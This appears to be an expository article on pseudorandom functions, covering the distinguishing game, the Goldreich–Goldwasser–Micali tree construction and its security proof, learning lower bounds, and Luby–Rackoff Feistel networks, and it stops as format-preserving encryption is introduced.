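# Pseudorandom functions and the limits of black-box querying

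## Telling a keyed function from a random one by asking questions

A pseudorandom function is a function with a secret key that is quick to compute with the key, but whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without it. Cryptographers use such functions to encrypt messages, to attach tags that show who sent a message, and to derive many keys from a single one. They expect nearly the same property of block ciphers such as AES, which is used for much of today's encrypted traffic. The theory also gives an exact treatment of the more general problem of how much an outsider can learn about a system from its outputs on inputs the outsider chooses.

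Turing (1950), *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the article that introduced the Turing test, describes a program whose replies are hard to predict by questioning it. Alan Turing was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because no complete set of rules governs what they do. He replied that failing to find such rules is poor evidence that there are none. If a search were sure to find them, an observer should be able to predict what any digital machine will do next after watching it for a reasonable time, "say a thousand years". His counterexample was a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1000 units of storage, that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. "I would defy anyone to learn from these replies", he wrote, enough to predict the reply to an untried number. At two seconds a reply, a thousand years of questioning yields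 about 16 billion replies, which covers fewer than two in every million possible inputs.

Turing offered no proof, and did not define what it would take to meet the challenge. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali supplied the definition in *How to Construct Random Functions* (conference paper 1984, full journal version 1986), which opens with his words. They replaced Turing's "anyone" with any efficient algorithm, and made the attacker's task easier by requiring it only to tell the function from a random one, rather than to predict a reply. They noted the analogy with the Turing test, where the interrogator also has only the replies to judge by.

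### The distinguishing game

A querier is any algorithm that can choose inputs to a system and see the outputs but cannot look inside. In this game, a referee tosses a coin and hides the result. If it lands heads, the referee draws a key K at random from all n-bit strings and sets up the keyed function F(K, x). If it lands tails, the referee sets up a random function R, whose output at each input is chosen independently and uniformly from all strings of the right length and then stays fixed. The querier sends inputs one at a time and sees each output. Its queries may be adaptive, meaning that each can depend on earlier answers. At the end it guesses "keyed" or "random". A querier with this task is called a distinguisher. Its designer knows exactly how F works, but not K or the result of the coin toss.

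The measure of success for a distinguisher D is its advantage:

advantage of D = | Pr[D outputs "keyed" when it queries F(K, ·)] − Pr[D outputs "keyed" when it queries R] |

The probabilities are taken over the choice of key, the choice of random function and any coins that D tosses. Subtracting the second term means that D gets no credit for favoring one answer regardless of the function. For example, a distinguisher that always outputs "keyed" is right in half of all games, but its advantage is zero. If D outputs "keyed" more often for the keyed function than for the random one, it correctly identifies which function it was given with probability one half plus half its advantage.

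The keyed function F(K, x) = K ⊕ x, where ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit without carrying, is easy to tell from a random one. Any single output is perfectly random because K is. But a distinguisher that queries two different inputs x₁ and x₂ and adds the outputs always gets x₁ ⊕ x₂, because the key cancels. A random function with 128-bit outputs gives the same result with probability 2^−128, so by the formula the advantage is 1 − 2^−128 after two queries.

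Those two queries could have been chosen in advance, but some flaws can be found only by adaptive querying, where each query can depend on earlier answers. Let F be a good keyed function and let y = F(K, 0). Suppose we change the function only at input y, so that its output there is all zeros. A fixed list of queries almost never exposes the change, because the list would have to contain y, which nobody can predict. An adaptive distinguisher queries 0, receives y, then queries y and receives all zeros.

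The referee can run the random side of the game without storing a whole random function. The table of a random function from n bits to n bits takes n·2^n bits, according to Garg's (2026) lecture slides, *Pseudorandom Functions*. For n = 128, that is about 4 × 10^40 bits. Barak (2005), in *Lecture 5*, describes a "lazy" evaluation that draws each output only when it is queried. The referee keeps a list of past queries and their outputs. A new input gets a fresh random string, which is added to the list, and a repeated input gets the string already there. Because each output is independent of all the others, drawing it late changes nothing that the distinguisher can see. As long as the distinguisher does not repeat a query, every answer it gets on the random side is a fresh, independent random string.

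The list grows with every new query, and two people who want to use the same random function would have to keep their lists identical. As Goldreich and colleagues point out, a keyed function avoids both problems because each person stores the key and computes the outputs without exchanging further messages.

A keyed function is a pseudorandom function (PRF) if it is easy to compute with the key and every efficient distinguisher has negligible advantage. Efficient means running in time polynomial in the key length n, and negligible means shrinking faster than one over any polynomial in n. These terms don't apply to a cipher with one fixed key length. *Pseudorandom Functions*, a survey by Bogdanov and Rosen, gives a definition that suits this case better, in which a family of functions is (t, ε)-pseudorandom if no distinguisher circuit of size at most t has an advantage above ε. Under both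 definitions, pseudorandomness is a property of the family when the key is random and secret. Someone who has the key can compute F at one input, compare the result with the reply to the same query, and be almost certain whether the function is keyed or random.

### One-way functions, generators and permutations

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm can find an input with that output except with negligible probability. Such a function can still have a good deal of visible structure. Goldreich and colleagues give the example of the RSA function, a standard candidate, whose inverse is multiplicative. Anyone who knows the inverse at x and at y can multiply the two to get the inverse at x·y. A random function has no such pattern, and a PRF must not have one either.

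A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one, even after reading the whole string. A PRF is like a generator whose output is too long to read in full, so the querier chooses which parts to read, and the output must look random wherever the querier chooses. A weak PRF only has to look random on randomly chosen inputs, which is enough for some encryption schemes.

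A keyed function that maps inputs to outputs one to one is compared with a random permutation instead of a random function. It is a pseudorandom permutation (PRP) if no efficient querier can tell the two apart with more than negligible advantage. It is a strong PRP if this still holds when the querier can also ask for the input that produces a chosen output. PRPs are the theoretical model of block ciphers. Luby and Rackoff (1988), in *How to Construct Pseudorandom Permutations from Pseudorandom Functions*, built PRPs from PRFs using ideas from the Data Encryption Standard, an older American cipher.

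### Finding the key, predicting an output, telling the difference

An attacker might want the key, the output at some new input, or only evidence that the function is not random. An attacker who recovers the key can normally achieve the other two goals, since the key gives every output. A successful predictor can also be used to build a distinguisher, which runs the predictor with its queries, takes its prediction for a new input x, then queries x and compares the results. The prediction tends to match if the function is keyed, but if it is a random function with ℓ-bit outputs, the prediction matches with probability 2^−ℓ, whatever method the predictor uses.

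A function can hide its key and still be predictable. For example, a function that ignores its key and always outputs zero reveals nothing about the key. A function can also be hard to predict without being pseudorandom. If its outputs all end in 0 but are otherwise random, a few queries are enough to distinguish it from a random function, but predicting a full output is still very hard.

A flaw like that last one does little harm in a message tag. Alice sends the message m with the tag F(K, m), Bob recomputes the tag, and a forger has to predict all of it. In a standard encryption scheme, however, the sender picks a random string r and sends r together with F(K, r) ⊕ m. If every output of F ends in 0, the last bit of every message is sent unencrypted. Designers ask for indistinguishability because they cannot foresee which regularity will matter in some later use. Indistinguishability also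 makes proofs short. In the method Bogdanov and Rosen describe, the scheme is first analysed with a truly random function in place of F, which is usually easy. If an efficient attack did noticeably better against the real scheme, the attack and the scheme together would form a distinguisher for F.

Predicting a keyed function's output is equivalent to distinguishing the function from a random one if the prediction task is easy enough. In an "exam" defined by Goldreich and colleagues, an algorithm queries the function on inputs of its choice, then names an input it has not tried. It receives the true output and a random string, in random order, and must identify the true output. They proved that no efficient algorithm succeeds with probability noticeably better than one half exactly when the keyed function passes every efficient distinguishing test.

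One direction of the proof repeats the argument about predictors. For the other, suppose a distinguisher asks q questions and has advantage ε, and that its first i questions are answered with true outputs and the rest with random strings. At i = 0 the distinguisher is in effect facing a random function, and at i = q the keyed one. As i goes from 0 to q, its probability of outputting "keyed" changes by ε in total, so the average change per step is ε/q. The exam-taker picks a step at random, submits that step's question as its exam, feeds one of the two strings it receives back to the distinguisher, and uses the final output to decide which string it was. It passes with probability at least ½ + ε/(2q). With a million questions and an advantage of one in a hundred, its edge over guessing is one in two hundred million. This is tiny but not negligible in the technical sense, because q/ε is polynomial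 whenever q and 1/ε are.

### Two answers are enough, for a querier with unlimited time

With unlimited computing time, a querier can distinguish a keyed function with a 128-bit key and 128-bit outputs from a random function using two queries. It requests the outputs at any two different inputs, computes the pair of outputs that each of the 2^128 keys would give, and outputs "keyed" if the pair it received is among them. If the function is keyed, this test always succeeds, because the search includes the real key. At most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible pairs match some key, so a random function produces a matching pair with probability at most 2^−128. The querier's advantage is therefore at least 1 − 2^−128.

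With 128-bit keys and outputs, one answer is not enough to tell a keyed function from a random one. There are as many possible outputs as keys, and if the keys scatter their outputs at random, about 63 per cent of all strings fit some key. In general, after m answers of ℓ bits each, a random function still fits some n-bit key with probability at most 2^(n − mℓ), which is small once mℓ exceeds n by several bits. With one-bit outputs and a 128-bit key, 138 answers bring this probability below one in a thousand.

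The same counting argument applies to Turing's program. A sixteen-figure number carries about 53 bits. Even if each of the 1000 units of storage held 40 bits, a querier who knew the machine and could try every program that fits in the store would need only about 760 replies to tell the program from a random function, because a random table of that length would almost certainly match no program. Bogdanov and Rosen similarly note that a number of random samples proportional to the key length contains enough information, in principle, to predict a PRF correctly on 99 per cent of inputs.

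The function is protected by the amount of computation needed to find the key from the answers. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. More queries do not help this search, because two answers already single out the key or nearly so. The definition allows a negligible advantage rather than requiring zero because a distinguisher can always guess one key, check it against two answers, and output "keyed" on a match. This takes almost no computation and gives an advantage of about 2^−128. Trying 2^80 keys raises the advantage to about 2^−48.

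### Whether such functions exist

A PRF therefore needs a search problem that can't be solved in practice, and nobody has proved that a suitable one exists. Researchers have proved that pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions exist. Goldreich and colleagues proved part of this with a tree construction that turns any pseudorandom generator into a PRF, and later work showed that any one-way function yields a generator. Bogdanov and Rosen rightly call the equivalence remarkable. A one-way function only has to keep an attacker from reconstructing an input, while a PRF has to withstand an attacker who chooses the questions and wins by spotting any regularity in the answers.

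A proof that either object exists would settle the P versus NP problem. P is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and NP is the class whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check. Finding a key that fits a given list of answers is a problem in NP, since checking a proposed key takes one computation per answer. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could find a fitting key whenever there was one, and the counting argument would become a practical attack on every keyed function. So the existence of PRFs implies P ≠ NP. The converse is not known. P ≠ NP would mean that, for some problems in NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, whereas a PRF needs the search to be hard for typical keys.

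P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. On 3 December, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, ranked it as the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Ten days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that researchers had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. In response, Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 per cent in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave the existence of one-way functions open, so for now cryptographers prove conditional statements, such as that a function is secure if the generator it uses is secure.

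## The Goldreich–Goldwasser–Micali tree: a pseudorandom function from any generator

A generator that doubles the length of its seed turns 128 random bits into 256 bits. A PRF with 128-bit inputs has 2^128 outputs, and whoever holds the key must be able to compute any one of them without first computing the others. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator, already known in the early 1980s, allows this kind of direct access. It repeatedly squares a number modulo a product of two large primes, and someone who knows the seed and the primes can jump straight to a bit exponentially far along. But its inventors had proved only that any single stretch of consecutive bits looks random. Goldreich and colleagues pointed out that someone who saw two stretches far apart might be able to compute all the other bits. Their tree construction works with any generator, and its proof covers whatever outputs the querier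 picks.

### Walking down the tree

Let G be a generator that takes an n-bit seed s and outputs 2n bits. Let G₀(s) be the left half of the output and G₁(s) the right half. The function F is defined by a binary tree of depth n whose root holds the key K. If a node holds the string s, its left child holds G₀(s) and its right child holds G₁(s). The bits of an n-bit input x give a path down from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and F(K, x) is the string at the leaf where the path ends.

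In a tree with three levels of branches, the input 101 leads to its output as follows:

- The root holds K.
- The first bit is 1, so go right, to a = G₁(K).
- The second bit is 0, so go left, to b = G₀(a).
- The third bit is 1, so go right, to F(K, 101) = G₁(b).

Evaluating the function at 101 takes three calls to the generator and keeps only half of each result. The input 100 follows the same path as far as b and ends at G₀(b), so the outputs at 100 and 101 are the two halves of G(b).

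This small tree has eight leaves, and a tree for 128-bit inputs has 2^128. The key holder stores only K and computes each leaf when needed by following its path from the root, which takes 128 generator calls.

The two halves of G's output must look random together. If G₀ and G₁ were the same function, each half could pass every test on its own, but every leaf of the tree would hold the same string. The definition of a generator excludes this case because it requires the whole output to pass.

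### Replacing the tree one level at a time

If some distinguisher D can tell the tree from a random function, the security proof turns D into a test that tells G's output from random bits. The proof uses a hybrid argument, which involves a series of imaginary trees. In tree i, the referee puts an independent random string in every node at level i, ignores everything above, and computes the levels below with G as usual. Tree 0 is the real keyed function, because its only random string is at the root, and tree n is a random function, because every leaf has its own random string.

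With three levels, the root's two children hold the halves of G(K) in tree 0 and 2n random bits in tree 1, and the rest of each tree is computed from them in the same way. D receives only strings computed from those children, never K itself. So if D outputs "keyed" more often for tree 0 than for tree 1, it can be used to test G. The test takes a 2n-bit string of unknown origin, writes its halves into the two children, computes the rest of the tree and runs D. Let ε be the largest advantage against G of any test with about this running time. Then D's probability of outputting "keyed" changes by at most ε between tree 0 and tree 1.

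Getting from tree 1 to tree 2 takes two replacements of this kind, one below each node at level 1, and getting from tree 2 to tree 3 takes four. Each adds at most ε to D's advantage, so D's advantage against the three-level tree is at most 7ε.

The same count for a 128-level tree gives a bound of (2^128 − 1)ε, which is useless even if ε is 2^−100. Kalai (2025) warns in *Lecture 7*, notes for an MIT course, that a level can have exponentially many nodes, and that the lemma for swapping many generator outputs for random strings fails for numbers that large.

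The proof avoids this problem because D makes only q queries. Each query follows a path with one node per level, so q queries reach at most q nodes at any level, and the rest can stay blank. To compare tree i with tree i + 1, the tester starts with q strings of 2n bits each, which are either all outputs of G on fresh random seeds or all truly random. When D queries an input x, the tester uses the first i bits of x to find a node at level i. If no earlier query reached that node, the tester takes the next unused string and writes its halves into the node's two children. Otherwise, the children are already filled. The tester then follows the remaining bits of x down to a leaf, using G, and returns the leaf's value.

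If the supply came from G, D's view is exactly that of tree i, with the unknown seeds in the place of the random strings at level i. If the supply is random, D's view is exactly that of tree i + 1. Adaptive queries make no difference, because each string in the supply is independent of everything D has seen before the tester uses it. Swapping the q strings one at a time costs at most qε, and there are n levels, so:

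advantage of D ≤ n · q · ε

The same argument turns a distinguisher for the tree into a distinguisher for G. If the first has advantage δ, the second has advantage at least δ/(qn), according to MIT's *Foundations of Cryptography Lecture 4*. The distinguisher for G picks a level and a position in the supply at random and puts the string it wants to test there.

Its running time is D's running time plus the time for at most n·q generator calls and for looking up which nodes D has already touched. On an ordinary computer, the lookups take little time. Bogdanov and Rosen measure algorithms by circuit size and use a simple lookup that takes on the order of n·q² gates. Their version of the theorem therefore protects only against distinguishers up to roughly the square root of the size that the generator resists. They attribute this loss to the lookup and note that other models of computation give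 better bounds.

They open their chapter on constructions with a warning from Oded Goldreich: "Beware of proofs by induction, especially in crypto." Here each level of the tree adds only qε to the attacker's advantage. If each level doubled the advantage instead, 128 levels would multiply it by 2^128.

In *Game Hopping in Lean*, Dziembowski, Fabiański and colleagues (2026) checked the argument by computer for a tree whose depth grows with the key length. To their knowledge, the only earlier machine-checked version covered a tree of depth three. General depth is harder because the number of comparisons grows with n, so one formal proof has to describe a chain of unspecified length. Their software verifies the bound on the advantage, but a reader still has to confirm by hand that the tester runs in polynomial time.

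### A trillion questions to a tree with 128 levels

Suppose the inputs have n = 128 bits, the distinguisher asks q = 2^40 questions (about a trillion), and no feasible test has an advantage above ε = 2^−100 against the generator. Then D's advantage is at most

2^7 · 2^40 · 2^−100 = 2^−53,

or about one in nine million billion. A more careful count gives 2^−53.5, because the levels near the root have fewer than 2^40 nodes to replace.

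The assumption about ε has to hold for the tester in the proof, which may make 2^47 generator calls on top of D's own work. It can't hold with 128-bit seeds, because a test could use those 2^47 calls to try random seeds and output "generator" if one of them matched, which would give an advantage of about 2^−81. With ε = 2^−81, the bound on D's advantage is only 2^−34. So the example needs seeds of at least 147 bits, and 256 bits would give a wide margin. The inputs can stay at 128 bits, since the depth of the tree and the length of the strings in it are separate choices.

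Most of the loss in the bound corresponds to a real attack. Two inputs that differ only in the last bit give the two halves of one generator output, so 2^40 well-chosen queries produce 2^39 complete outputs of G on unknown seeds. An attacker can store these outputs in a table, then try seeds offline and check each trial against all of them at once. With 128-bit seeds, each trial succeeds with probability 2^−89, compared with 2^−128 against a single output. So no proof can remove the factor q from a theorem that covers every generator. The attack gains a factor of 2^39 and the proof allows for 2^47, so a better analysis of the same tree could improve the bound by at most a factor of 256.

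*Hardness Preserving Constructions of Pseudorandom Functions* (Jain, Pietrzak and Tentes, 2012) expresses the loss in bits. A generator has σ bits of security if no distinguisher of size 2^σ has an advantage above 2^−σ. The paper's analysis guarantees that the tree keeps any fraction below half of the generator's bits of security if the attacker can make as many queries as its running time allows, and nearly all of them if the number of queries is far smaller than the running time.

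When many people use the same function with different keys and an attacker can obtain some of those keys during the attack, the simple proof loses a further factor equal to the number of users. For a million users, this would turn 2^−53 into about 2^−33. Morgan, Pass and Shi (2020), in *On the Adaptive Security of MACs and PRFs*, showed that black-box proofs from standard assumptions cannot make this reduction tight. Some functions built on specific algebraic assumptions have proofs with a much smaller loss for a single key, but they are less general than the tree.

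### Two queries break the tree if input lengths vary

The proof relies on D never seeing the seeds inside the tree, which holds only if all inputs have the same length.

Suppose the tree also accepts shorter inputs and returns the string at the node where each input's path ends. A distinguisher queries 10, receives b, and then queries 101. If it is querying the tree, the second answer is G₁(b), which the distinguisher can compute because G is public. A random function returns G₁(b) with probability 2^−n. The distinguisher's advantage is therefore 1 − 2^−n after two queries, however good the generator is.

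One repair is to encode inputs so that none is a prefix of another, for example by starting each with its length in a fixed number of bits. Every answer then comes from a node with no other answers below it, and the proof holds. Another repair uses a generator whose output is three times as long as its seed. Two parts become the children's seeds as before, and the third becomes the output at that node and is never used as a seed.

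The key also has to be at the root, because the generator's guarantee covers only random, hidden seeds. If the input were at the root and the key gave the directions, the querier would choose the seed. Any good generator can be changed so that the all-zero seed produces all zeros, and it is still good because a random seed is almost never all zeros. With this generator in the swapped tree, querying the all-zero input returns all zeros whatever the key is, so one query is enough to distinguish the function from a random one.

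The key has to stay secret, as with any PRF, and so do the strings inside the tree, because anyone who has the string at a node can compute every leaf below it. Punctured keys use this property to reveal all of the tree except one path, and some designers use the tree to limit what a chip leaks about its key. Bogdanov and Rosen describe what security remains once the key is public. For some generators, someone with the key can efficiently find an input whose output is all zeros, which would be infeasible for a random function. But for certain parameter settings and a non-negligible fraction of inputs, finding the input from the key and the output stays hard.

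### No efficient learner for every efficient function

Goldreich and colleagues used a comparison to physics to introduce a consequence for learning. Predicting nature may seem feasible if its laws are simple, experimenters can choose their experiments, and an approximate account is good enough. One might similarly conjecture that an algorithm can learn an approximation of any function that is easy to compute with some hidden key, by querying the function for a while.

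If one-way functions exist, the tree refutes this conjecture. Take the first bit of each output as the function to learn, and suppose a learner queries it at a million inputs of its choice, then picks a new input and predicts the bit there correctly 60 per cent of the time. This learner can distinguish the tree's function from a random one with advantage 0.1, since it would predict a random function's bit correctly only half the time. By the bound for the tree, it therefore yields a test for the generator with an advantage of about 8 × 10^−10 when n = 128. If the number of queries is polynomial, the advantage shrinks by only a polynomial factor, so an efficient learner with a noticeable advantage would break the generator.

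The learner fails even though it chooses both its queries and the input whose output it predicts. It also fails for randomly chosen keys, so the difficulty isn't confined to a few contrived functions in the family. An algorithm that could learn every efficiently computable function would break every generator, and one-way functions would not exist. MIT credits Kearns and Valiant (1994) with the corresponding theorem that, if PRFs exist, there are classes of functions that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn.

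This is a limit on universal learners, and many narrower classes remain learnable. For example, one query to the function K ⊕ x reveals its key. Bogdanov and Rosen suggest using the connection in both directions, by testing any algorithm believed to learn a class of functions on the proposed PRFs in that class, where it will either fail or break a PRF.

Goldreich and colleagues also remark that the tree's functions stay unpredictable even if a learner could learn the underlying one-way function, or its inverse, after querying it for a while. A tree built from RSA, for instance, hides the multiplicative pattern in RSA's inverse.

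A counting argument like the earlier one shows how few examples a learner with unlimited time would need. Suppose a family of functions has 128-bit keys and one-bit outputs, and the learner sees the outputs at 9,300 random inputs, then picks any key that fits them all. A key whose function is wrong on more than one per cent of inputs fits each example with probability below 0.99, so it fits all 9,300 with probability below 2.6 × 10^−41. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys, so the chance that any such key fits all the examples is below one per cent. The learner therefore has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding a function that is right on at least 99 per cent of inputs, without choosing which inputs to see, though it may have to search through 2^128 keys.

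### The cost of n calls in a row

Each generator call on a path needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't speed up the descent. A one-megabyte message used directly as an input would take eight million calls.

Leonid Levin's remedy, as Jain and colleagues describe it, is to hash the message to a short string and use that string as the path. The hash function needs its own secret key but no cryptographic strength, because it only has to make collisions unlikely between any two messages fixed in advance. If it outputs u bits and the attacker makes q queries, the hashing adds at most about q² · 2^(1−u) to the attacker's advantage. For 2^40 queries, u = 134 makes this term 2^−53, the same as the bound for the tree in the earlier example. So 134 calls to the generator are enough for a message of any length. In the asymptotic theory, the number of calls only has to grow faster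 than log n.

Wider branching also shortens the path. With a generator that produces 256 blocks from one seed, each node has 256 children, and a 128-bit input takes 16 steps instead of 128. This saves computation if the generator can produce the one block on the path without computing the other 255.

Jain and colleagues further reduced the number of generator calls for the case where attackers see only a limited number of outputs. They hash the input to about 3·log₂ q bits and use the result to follow the tree to a leaf. The hash is so short that some inputs collide, so they use the string in the leaf to select a second hash function and apply it to the original input, which separates inputs that reached the same leaf. The construction makes about 21·log₂ q generator calls, regardless of the input length. For q = 2^40 this is 840 calls, more than 134, so the gain appears only with much longer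 seeds and a suitable limit on queries. Their analysis covers limits of 2^√n queries or more. *Hardness Preserving Constructions of Pseudorandom Functions, Revisited* (Chandran and Garg, 2012) addresses smaller limits.

When the number of queries can be any polynomial, no known construction from an arbitrary generator makes fewer calls than the tree with Levin's hashing. Naor and Reingold's shallower constructions start from stronger ingredients. Beimel, Malkin and Mazor (2024), in *Structural Lower Bounds on Black-Box Constructions of Pseudorandom Functions*, proved that the tree is essentially optimal among similar trees. They allowed a different rule for computing the children at each level, any constant number of branches, and a path that depends arbitrarily on both key and input. No black-box proof can show that such a tree with only about log n levels is a PRF. They also showed that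 the key of a black-box construction cannot be much shorter than the seeds it feeds to the generator.

Their result left open whether a quite different construction could use a single call. One candidate hashes x to a seed, calls G once, multiplies the result bit by bit with a secret string k, and outputs the sum of the products modulo 2. Lower-bound proofs usually replace G with a random function and look for an attacker that breaks the construction with few queries to G. Such a proof cannot exclude this candidate, because with a truly random G its outputs are statistically close to random for anyone who sees only polynomially many of them.

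Alon, Dinur and Venkitasubramaniam (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Black-Box Constructions of Pseudorandom Functions*, overcame this obstacle by imagining an attacker that queries G on every possible seed and looks for a key that fits most of the answers. This attacker is extremely inefficient, but any black-box security proof would have to work with it too. They showed how to imitate it efficiently by tracking the seeds on which the proof queries G. If the proof succeeded, combining it with the imitation would break a secure generator.

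They conclude that a construction that fixes all its generator calls in advance needs a number of calls that grows at least about as fast as n/log n, where n is the seed length or the input length, whichever is smaller. This excludes the single-call candidate and every other construction with a constant number of such calls, even if the goal is only a weak PRF with one-bit outputs. The theorem assumes that the number of times the security proof runs the attacker does not depend on how many queries the attacker makes. Alon and colleagues believe all proofs in the literature satisfy this condition.

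Each call in the tree takes its seed from the previous call's output, so the calls are not fixed in advance, and with Levin's hashing the tree can therefore use far fewer than n/log n of them. Alon and colleagues have a lower bound for such constructions only when the output is long compared with the number of extra bits each generator call supplies. Whether a few sequential calls could replace the whole descent through the tree is still open.

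## Feistel networks: how many rounds make a pseudorandom permutation

The tree turns any generator into a PRF, but a PRF may send two inputs to the same output, and a block cipher must let the recipient recover the original block. A Feistel network, named after the IBM cryptographer Horst Feistel, turns any keyed function into a keyed permutation that is as easy to invert as to compute. IBM used it in the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s, when, as Bogdanov and Rosen note, nobody had a method for stating what security such a cipher should have. Luby and Rackoff wanted to know whether this part of the design was sound.

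A Feistel round splits a block of 2n bits into a left half L and a right half R. It moves R to the left side, and adds a keyed function f of R to the other half:

(L, R) → (R, L ⊕ f(R))

If L = 0110, R = 1011 and f(1011) = 0011, the round outputs 1011 on the left and 0110 ⊕ 0011 = 0101 on the right. To undo the round, the key holder reads 1011 from the left half, computes f(1011) = 0011 again and XORs it with 0101 to recover 0110. This doesn't require inverting f, so f can be any function, even a constant one.

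DES applies 16 such rounds to 64-bit blocks and derives a 48-bit key for each round from a single 56-bit key. Luby and Rackoff wrote that the DES round function is "not by any stretch of the imagination pseudorandom". They replaced it with a PRF, gave each round its own independent key, and asked how many rounds make a pseudorandom permutation.

### From one round to three

One round falls to a single query, because the left half of the output is R.

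After two rounds, the left half of the output is L ⊕ f₁(R), where f₁ is the first round's function. This looks random in a single answer, but a distinguisher can make two queries with the same right half R and different left halves L₁ and L₂. When it XORs the left halves of the two outputs, f₁(R) cancels, as the key did in K ⊕ x, and L₁ ⊕ L₂ remains. A random permutation gives this result with probability about 2^−n, so the distinguisher's advantage is close to 1 however good the round functions are.

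With a third round, the network computes an internal value a and then the two halves of the output, S and T:

a = L ⊕ f₁(R)

S = R ⊕ f₂(a)

T = a ⊕ f₃(S)

Luby and Rackoff proved that three rounds are enough if the distinguisher can only make forward queries. Suppose first that f₁, f₂ and f₃ are truly random functions. If a has not occurred in an earlier query, f₂(a) is a fresh random string, so S is uniformly random. If S is also new, f₃(S) is fresh, so T is uniformly random too. Until some value of a or S repeats, the distinguisher therefore sees exactly what it would see if it were querying a random function on 2n bits.

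Such repeats are rare. Two different queries with the same R must have different L, so they always have different values of a. If their right halves differ, f₁ adds independent random strings to the two left halves, and the values of a agree with probability 2^−n. The q queries form fewer than q²/2 pairs, so the probability of any repeat in a is at most q²/2^(n+1). The same bound holds for S, so the probability of a repeat in either is at most q²/2^n.

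Before the first repeat in a, the answers are random strings that carry no information about f₁, so an adaptive distinguisher cannot use them to steer a towards a repeat. The proof therefore draws all the answers first, which fixes all the queries, and then draws f₁ independently of them.

The last step puts the PRFs back one round at a time, by a hybrid argument like the one for the tree. The tester sends the inputs of one round to the function under test and computes the other two rounds itself. If δ is the largest advantage of any such tester, then

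advantage of D ≤ q²/2^n + 3δ

Comparing the network with a random permutation instead of a random function adds at most q²/2^(2n+1), which is far smaller.

With 64-bit halves and a million queries, the first term is about one in 18 million. If the round functions are Goldreich–Goldwasser–Micali trees, the whole block cipher depends only on a generator, and each block takes 3 × 64 = 192 generator calls. With the 32-bit halves of DES, the bound reaches 1, and so guarantees nothing, after 2^16 = 65,536 blocks, or half a megabyte of data.

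A better proof could not raise that limit much for three rounds. If a distinguisher keeps R fixed and varies L, two of the answers will probably have the same S after about 2^(n/2) queries. In a three-round network, the T values of those two answers always differ by L₁ ⊕ L₂, because f₃(S) cancels. For a random permutation, two answers with the same S have this difference in T with probability about 2^−n.

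### An inverse query breaks three rounds, and a fourth repairs them

A strong PRP also has to withstand a querier who can ask which input produces a chosen output. Three rounds fail this test after three queries:

- Query (L₁, R) and receive (S₁, T₁).
- Query (L₂, R), with L₂ different from L₁, and receive (S₂, T₂).
- Ask for the input whose output is (S₂, T₂ ⊕ L₁ ⊕ L₂), and look at its right half R′.

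Undoing the third round for the last query gives the internal value

a′ = T₂ ⊕ L₁ ⊕ L₂ ⊕ f₃(S₂)

Since T₂ ⊕ f₃(S₂) is the internal value of the second query, L₂ ⊕ f₁(R), this simplifies to

a′ = L₁ ⊕ f₁(R)

which is the internal value a₁ of the first query. The distinguisher has forced the repeat that forward queries almost never produce. Undoing the second round gives R′ = S₂ ⊕ f₂(a₁), and the first answer shows that f₂(a₁) = R ⊕ S₁. So

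R′ = R ⊕ S₁ ⊕ S₂

The distinguisher has every value on the right-hand side, so it can check the equation. The equation always holds for three Feistel rounds, but holds with probability about 2^−n for a random permutation.

The attack works because an attacker making inverse queries can change a by a known amount by changing T. A fourth round prevents this by giving the network two internal values between input and output. The first round's function randomises one of them against forward queries, and the fourth round's function randomises the other against inverse queries. Luby and Rackoff stated that four rounds with independent PRFs give a strong PRP, but omitted the proof because it closely follows the one for three rounds.

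The fourth round does not let the key holder answer many more queries safely. In *Attacks Only Get Better*, Hoang, Miller and Trieu worked out exactly how many queries a known forward-query attack on four rounds needs. The attacker again keeps R fixed, and counts pairs of queries whose left outputs differ by the same amount as their left inputs. Such pairs turn up about twice as often as they would for a random permutation. With 7 · 2^(n/2) queries, the expected number is about 49 instead of 24 or 25, and the advantage is at least one half when the halves have 16 bits or more. For 32-bit halves, this takes about 459,000 queries.

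### Five rounds and more

More rounds raise the limit. Jacques Patarin proved that six rounds withstand up to about 2^(3n/4) queries. He later proved in *Luby-Rackoff* (2003) that seven rounds withstand 2^(n(1−ε)) forward queries for any fixed ε above zero, and that ten rounds withstand the same number when queries can go in both directions. An earlier proof reached this level only as the number of rounds tended to infinity.

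Patarin later showed that fewer rounds suffice. *Breaking the FF3 Format Preserving Encryption* (Durak and Vaudenay, 2017) reports in its summary of his results that five rounds are secure against forward queries, and six against queries in both directions, as long as the number of queries stays well below 2^n. Four rounds give the same security if the attacker sees inputs and outputs but chooses neither. With 64-bit halves, the fifth and sixth rounds raise the limit from about four billion queries to nearly 2^64. These results assume truly random round functions, but they hold against attackers with unlimited computing time.

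Against such attackers, further rounds add little. Each round's function is a table of 2^n entries of n bits each, so r rounds contain r · n · 2^n secret bits. Each answer reveals 2n bits. After slightly more than r · 2^n / 2 answers from a random permutation, almost certainly no Feistel network with r rounds will match them all, so an attacker who could search through all the tables would know whether it was querying a Feistel network or a random permutation. For six rounds, that is about 3 · 2^n queries. Nobody could carry out the search, or even collect the answers, with 64-bit halves. But if each half is only three decimal digits, the answers are easy to collect and the search has shortcuts.

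### Encrypting six digits

A database with a sixteen-digit field for card numbers has no room for a 128-bit AES block. Format-preserving encryption solves this by turning a string of digits into another string of digits of the same length. In March 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved two such methods, FF1 and FF3, in Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*. Both are Feistel networks whose round functions use AES, with ten rounds in FF1 and eight in FF3. Each half of the string is a number below some N (1000 for a six-digit string), and addition modulo N replaces ⊕.

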